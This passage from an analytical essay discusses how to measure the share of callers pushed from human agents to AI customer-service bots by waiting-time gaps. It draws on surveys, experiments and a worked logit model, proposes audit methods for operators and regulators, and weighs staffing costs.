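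The waits in Kagan and colleagues' experiment averaged 40 or 80 seconds in total, and the participants had no real problem to solve. Doubling the waits lowered the bot's share by about 4 percentage points, so the results may not carry over to a fifty-minute queue. The experiment is better evidence of what people dislike about bots than of how long they will wait to avoid one.

### What people say they would do

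Surveys ask about waits of minutes instead of seconds, but respondents don't actually have to wait. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) quotes a survey of 594 consumers by Callvu, which sells customer-service software. In it, 81 per cent said they would rather wait a minute or more for a person than use an AI assistant immediately. But only 12 per cent would wait more than five minutes but less than 11, and another 16 per cent would wait at least 11. The committee's source gives these last two figures as percentages of the 81 per cent, which would mean that 23 per cent of all respondents would wait more than five minutes, or 28 per cent if the figures are percentages of everyone. Either way, most of the 81 per cent would wait no more than five minutes.

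Such answers can also go out of date quickly. In March 2024, 14 per cent of Callvu's respondents said they would try AI at once. By October, 37 per cent of a new sample said so, according to Callvu's *Massive Opinion Shift* (2025).

Lorikeet's *Consumer Attitudes Toward AI Customer Support* (2026) shows how much people's answers depend on the question. Lorikeet, which also sells AI support, surveyed 1,083 people in the United States and Europe. When asked which they preferred, 68 per cent said a human and 7 per cent said AI. When the human meant a 15-minute wait and the AI was available immediately, 44 per cent chose AI. Lorikeet says 24 points of the increase came from people who had preferred a human, which would leave 44 per cent still choosing a human, an even split at 15 minutes. The type of problem also mattered, with 71 per cent happy to use AI to reset a password but only 29 per cent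 to dispute a charge.

Just over half of Lorikeet's respondents said they would stop waiting for a human within 15 minutes. Callers who gave up on the US Social Security line had held for at least 22 minutes on average. People will probably wait longer for a missing pension payment than for help with an online order, so an auditor should not apply a figure from one service to another.

Another survey, by the research firm Metrigy, seems to contradict the experiment. It found that 80 per cent of 503 consumers would prefer a human even if they were sure that an AI agent would solve their problem. In Kagan and colleagues' tests of identical routes, only about half chose the human. Survey respondents gave up nothing by choosing a human, while the "human" in the tests was only a set of prompts on a screen, so the true preference may lie somewhere in between.

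Many people also want to be able to reach a human, even if they don't always do so. In a Gartner (2026) survey of 3,566 customers, 87 per cent said a company that uses generative AI must offer a way to reach a person. But half said AI made their dealings with companies easier, so someone can be content with a bot and still object to losing access to a person.

### A model of the choice

A logit model turns evidence like this into an estimate of how many people a given gap moves. It gives each route a score, which falls as the route takes more time, and converts the difference between the scores into a probability. With two routes, it is:

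share choosing a person = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b × gap))

The gap is the number of extra minutes it takes to reach a person, *a* is how strongly callers prefer a person when both routes take the same effort, and *b* is how much each extra minute reduces their preference for a person.

Suppose an office finds that 70 per cent of callers choose a person when effort is equal and 40 per cent do when reaching the person takes ten minutes longer. Then *a* is ln(70/30) = 0.85. At ten minutes the score is ln(40/60) = −0.41, so *b* is (0.85 + 0.41) / 10, or about 0.125 a minute. Callers split evenly when the score is zero, which happens at 0.85 / 0.125, or about 7 extra minutes.

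The odds make the pattern easier to see. At equal effort they are 70 to 30, or 2.33. Every ten minutes multiplies them by the same factor, 0.286:

| Extra time to reach a person | Odds of choosing a person | Share choosing a person | Displaced share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 70% | – |
| 10 minutes | 0.67 | 40% | 30 points |
| 20 minutes | 0.19 | 16% | 54 points |
| 30 minutes | 0.05 | 5% | 65 points |

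The displaced share is the percentage of all callers who would choose a person if both options took equal effort, but don't because of the actual gap. With a 30-minute gap, it is 65 per cent. If the office reported only that 95 per cent of callers used the bot, readers couldn't tell that about two-thirds of callers would have preferred a person.

The 65-point estimate depends on the model, because the office observed choices only for waits of up to ten minutes and the figure for 30 minutes is extrapolated. In an alternative model, 15 per cent of callers will wait for a person however long it takes, close to the 16 per cent who said they would in Lorikeet's survey, and the rest follow a logit curve. This model fits the two observations equally well but predicts that 17 per cent choose a person at 30 minutes, which makes the displaced share 53 points. To estimate the share displaced by a 30-minute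 wait, an auditor needs data from waits close to that length.

The two-route model also assumes that everyone who doesn't choose a person uses the bot. In practice some people give up, as most of the missing applicants did when Social Security offices closed. The logit model can include giving up as a third choice with its own score, and an auditor should report that group separately. If 65 in 100 callers no longer choose a person, it matters a great deal whether 5 or 40 of them got no service.

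### A logit model of real choices

Health researchers often estimate such models with discrete choice experiments, surveys in which people choose repeatedly between services that differ in several ways. In *Caregiver Preferences for AI-Supported Telemedicine in Pediatric Palliative Care*, Godoy Junior, Peñarrubia-San-Florencio and colleagues (2026) asked 31 parents of seriously ill children to choose 12 times each between online advice services. Some services used AI to give immediate guidance on common concerns and pass other cases to doctors and nurses, while others had only doctors and nurses. These staff took between six and 48 hours to reply, depending on the service.

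In the model, leaving out the AI raised a service's score by 0.92. Compared with a six-hour wait for a reply, a 12-hour wait lowered the score by 0.62 and a 24-hour wait lowered it by 1.37. On average, caregivers would therefore accept a 12-hour wait to have a service without AI, but not a 24-hour wait. Drawing a straight line between those two points gives a limit of about 17 hours.

Preferences varied around this average, and the model's estimate of that variation implies that about a quarter of caregivers preferred the service with AI. All these numbers are rough, since Godoy Junior and colleagues had fewer than the 56 participants they wanted, and the estimate for 12 hours was only borderline significant. Caregivers were also choosing whether to add AI to a clinical team, not whether to replace the team with it.

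### Putting a price on the gap

If a caller's time is worth $30 an hour, a 30-minute gap pushes her towards the bot as hard in the model as a $15 charge for speaking to an adviser would. The preference for a person is worth about seven minutes, or $3.40.

Now take callers with the same preference for a person, worth $3.40, but very little free time. They might be looking after a parent between two jobs, so that an hour is worth $90 to them:

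| | Time worth $30 an hour | Time worth $90 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a 10-minute gap | $5 | $15 |
| Gap at which the balance tips | 7 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Share choosing a person at a 10-minute gap | 40% | 5% |
| Displaced share at a 10-minute gap | 30 points | 65 points |

Ten minutes displaces as large a share of the busier callers as 30 minutes does of the others. An office that reported a single displaced share for all callers would miss this difference.

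If we valued time by wages, we would often get the comparison backwards. A care worker on $12 an hour would seem to lose only $6 in 30 minutes, although she may have less time to spare than a lawyer who bills $300 an hour. People's behaviour is a better guide, but the resulting estimates can be surprising. Deshpande and Li's calculation from the office closures implied that people acted as if an hour were worth about $100.

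An auditor can avoid part of the problem by reporting results in minutes. *Patient Information and Surgery Decisions*, an experiment in which the options included hip replacement, randomly varied waiting times and measured what people would give up in time instead of money. Using time is still unusual. Of the 27 choice studies reviewed in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, eight expressed trade-offs in money and only two in time. Reporting minutes doesn't solve the problem of averages, because the same wait is harder on some people than on others. *A determination of patient preferences for China online outpatient follow-up clinics* found that waiting time mattered most overall, but that preferences varied with age and chronic illness.

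### Competition law's quality test

Competition authorities ask a similar question when they decide which products compete with each other. They usually imagine one company that controls every product in a proposed market, and ask whether it could profitably impose a lasting price rise of 5 or 10 per cent. If too many customers would leave, the market must also include whatever they would switch to.

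That test doesn't work for a free service, because a 5 per cent increase in a price of zero is still zero. Authorities can instead ask about a small but significant and lasting decrease in quality (the SSNDQ test). Suppose a company earns $8 a month from each customer and could save $1 per customer by letting its support queue grow. If it loses a share *x* of its customers, it earns (1 − *x*) × $9 for each customer it had before, so the longer queue raises its profit only if *x* is below about 11 per cent.

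Authorities seldom put numbers on this test. "5 per cent worse" has no agreed meaning, because quality has many parts and customers weigh them differently. An authority would also need to know how much the company saves by offering less, and companies rarely change one aspect of quality and nothing else. In its Google Android case, the European Commission applied the test without a precise measure, and the EU's General Court accepted this in 2022.

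Unlike some other aspects of quality, waiting time has a unit, so an auditor could estimate the effect of adding five minutes. The effect depends heavily on the existing gap. In the invented office, increasing the gap from zero to five minutes lowers the share choosing a person from 70 to 55 per cent, while increasing it from 30 to 35 minutes lowers the share from 5 to 3 per cent. An auditor who tested a small change at an office with a long queue would find almost no response and might conclude that waiting hardly matters there, when the existing wait would already have displaced nearly everyone it could.

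The test also assumes that an operator loses something when people leave. A shop that neglects its phone line may lose customers to a rival. But the assumption fails for a benefits office whose callers move to its bot, because the office keeps all of them and serves them more cheaply.

### An audit of both routes

The auditor should first ask the operator for any tests it has already run, since companies such as Amazon have tested their own designs in randomised experiments. The auditor should then count the steps and minutes each route takes. Estimating the displaced share requires five further kinds of evidence.

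Linked logs should follow each case from the first menu to the outcome, across both routes. They should record when the caller asked for a person, how long each stage took, who ended the contact and whether the caller made contact again within a week. Reports should give the spread of times for each type of problem, including the slowest tenth.

**Test callers** can find what a menu leaves out, which logs don't record. Trained callers take the same invented case through both routes at random times and check the answers against a known solution. If the true failure rate is near 50 per cent, about 385 calls give a margin of error of 5 percentage points. The National Audit Office put 53 questions to HMRC's digital assistant. Even if those were a random sample of real questions, the margin would be about 13 points.

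**Randomised waits.** The clearest evidence would come from a trial like the one suggested for Social Security's phone line, in which a random sample of callers hear how long each route takes and can choose a person without waiting. Moving one in 100 callers to the front of the queue would barely lengthen anyone else's wait. Other groups could get a five-minute or a 15-minute wait, so that the auditor could measure the shape of the curve instead of relying on the formula. The trial needs about 1,500 callers in each group to have a good chance of detecting a change from 40 to 45 per cent. At one caller in 100, that takes about 150,000 calls, which a busy national phone line gets in a day or two. If an operator can't randomise callers but changes its offices one at a time, the auditor can use the dates of those changes, as economists did in Indiana.

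The simple abandonment rate understates how many people would hang up if the wait were longer. Suppose 100 people join a queue, and 20 hang up in the first five minutes. Advisers then answer 40 of the remaining 80. Of the 40 still waiting, 20 hang up in the next five minutes, and advisers answer the rest. In total, 40 of the 100 callers hang up, so the abandonment rate is 40 per cent. But four in five callers last the first five minutes, and only half of those still waiting last the next five, so the chance of lasting ten minutes is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent. If nobody had answered, about 60 per cent would have hung up by then.

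Making this calculation for each group can reveal differences that the average hides. In *Should This Call Be AI or Human?*, a survey by Answering Service Care, which sells phone-answering services, people aged 18 to 24 said they would wait 17 minutes on a routine call, but those over 55 said only seven. The older group was also the most likely to insist on a human for important calls. The source is weak, but if real callers behave like this, a ten-minute queue would lose many of the people who most want to speak to a human. The auditor could check for the same pattern by language, disability and type of work, if the operator has that data.

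The auditor needs several years of records to tell whether people moved to the bot because the phone line got worse or because the bot got better. These records should cover the human route's waiting times, opening hours, staff numbers and success rates, and the date of every change to the bot.

### A better bot can produce the same gap

Suppose the gap grows from 10 minutes to 30 at two offices. At the first, a person still takes 35 minutes, but the bot's time falls from 25 minutes to 5. At the second, the bot still takes 5 minutes, but a person's time rises from 15 minutes to 35. In the model, the share choosing a person falls from 40 to 5 per cent at both offices.

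The effect on callers is very different. A logit model can also value the two routes together, in minutes:

value = ln(e^(a − b × minutes for a person) + e^(−b × minutes for the bot)) / b

By this measure, the average caller is about 16 minutes better off at the office with the improved bot and about four minutes worse off at the office with the slower phone line. The loss is much smaller than the 20 extra minutes because most callers either already used the bot or switch to it. An auditor should report this average gain or loss beside the displaced share, which is the same at both offices.

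*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site, covering 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats. Letting an AI agent handle standard requests, with people stepping in when needed, made service significantly faster without materially changing its quality. Workers maintained quality when they stepped in because the AI had reached its limits, but were less successful when the customer was already frustrated. Transfer records should therefore include the reason the bot handed over each case.

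### Preferences change with use

The model assumes that a fixed 70 per cent of people prefer a person at equal effort, but using a bot can change that number. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) asked people whether they would rather talk about an emotional experience with an AI or with a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text chat with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a human.

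If a bot shifted preferences by that much at the invented office, the share preferring a person at equal effort would fall from 70 to about 45 per cent. The displaced share at a 30-minute gap would fall from 65 points to 43, even though the queue was just as long. An auditor who arrived after a year of long waits would measure less pressure, partly because the waits had already pushed people to the bot and changed their preferences.

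It isn't obvious which number is right, because some callers may have come to like the bot and others may just be used to it, like the people who stayed with Bing. The auditor could report both figures, using new callers to estimate what people want before the bot can change their preferences. Preferences may shift less when the calls are about routine business. In a 28-day study of 981 people that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI, daily chats moved preferences towards AI only when the conversations became personal.

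The experiments also suggest that pushing people into using AI worsens their experience even when the service is identical. Among people who talked to the AI, those who had asked for a human enjoyed the conversation less and found it less empathetic than those who had asked for AI. Automated ratings of the AI's replies showed no difference in empathy between the two groups.

### Gaming the target

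If a regulator limits the gap, an operator can meet the limit by making the bot slower or by answering the phone quickly with staff who can't solve anything. Limits on waiting times have similar weaknesses. An earlier version of California's bill would have required companies to connect customers to a person within five minutes. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called that version's limits too rigid and said gaps in enforcement undermined the bill's goals.

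The displaced share is harder to fake than a waiting time if an outsider runs the trial, but an operator that runs its own can influence the result, for example by praising the bot just before asking callers to choose. Regulators would do better to use the displaced share to decide where to investigate than to cap it. They should also publish the time and success rate of each route, so that making one worse isn't mistaken for progress.

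### When there are too few staff

Operators can reasonably object that they don't have enough staff to serve everyone who wants to talk to a person. The queue then settles at the length where the number of callers willing to wait matches the number that staff can serve. In the invented office, a 30-minute gap means advisers serve about 5 callers in 100. If the office doubled its advisers, the shorter queue would draw callers back from the bot, so the gap would fall only to about 24 minutes. Reducing the gap to 10 minutes would take about eight times as many advisers as now. These figures leave out callers who need an adviser after the bot fails to help them.

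More advisers would also cost more, and CalChamber (2026), the state chamber of commerce, gave this as one of its objections to California's bill. A public office would have to raise the extra money through taxes or take it from other services. In palliative care for children, which Godoy Junior and colleagues studied, specialists are scarce whatever the budget.

However, a company can add a bot without making the human route worse. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, modelled a company that decides how many agents to employ, how well to train its bot and how long agents should work on a problem before passing it to an expert. Customers see the result and choose a route. In some cases, the company did best by keeping its agents after adding a bot and letting them give each customer better service.

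An office with too few staff can also decide which callers they serve first. Kagan and colleagues calculated that giving a slightly shorter queue to callers whose problems the bot had not solved would cut staffing costs by 11.5 to 14.7 per cent, because more people would be willing to try the bot. This helps those callers, but the policy works partly by making everyone who goes straight to a person wait longer. An auditor would have to count that longer wait as friction too, and check whether the people who wait longer are those whose problems the bot can't solve.
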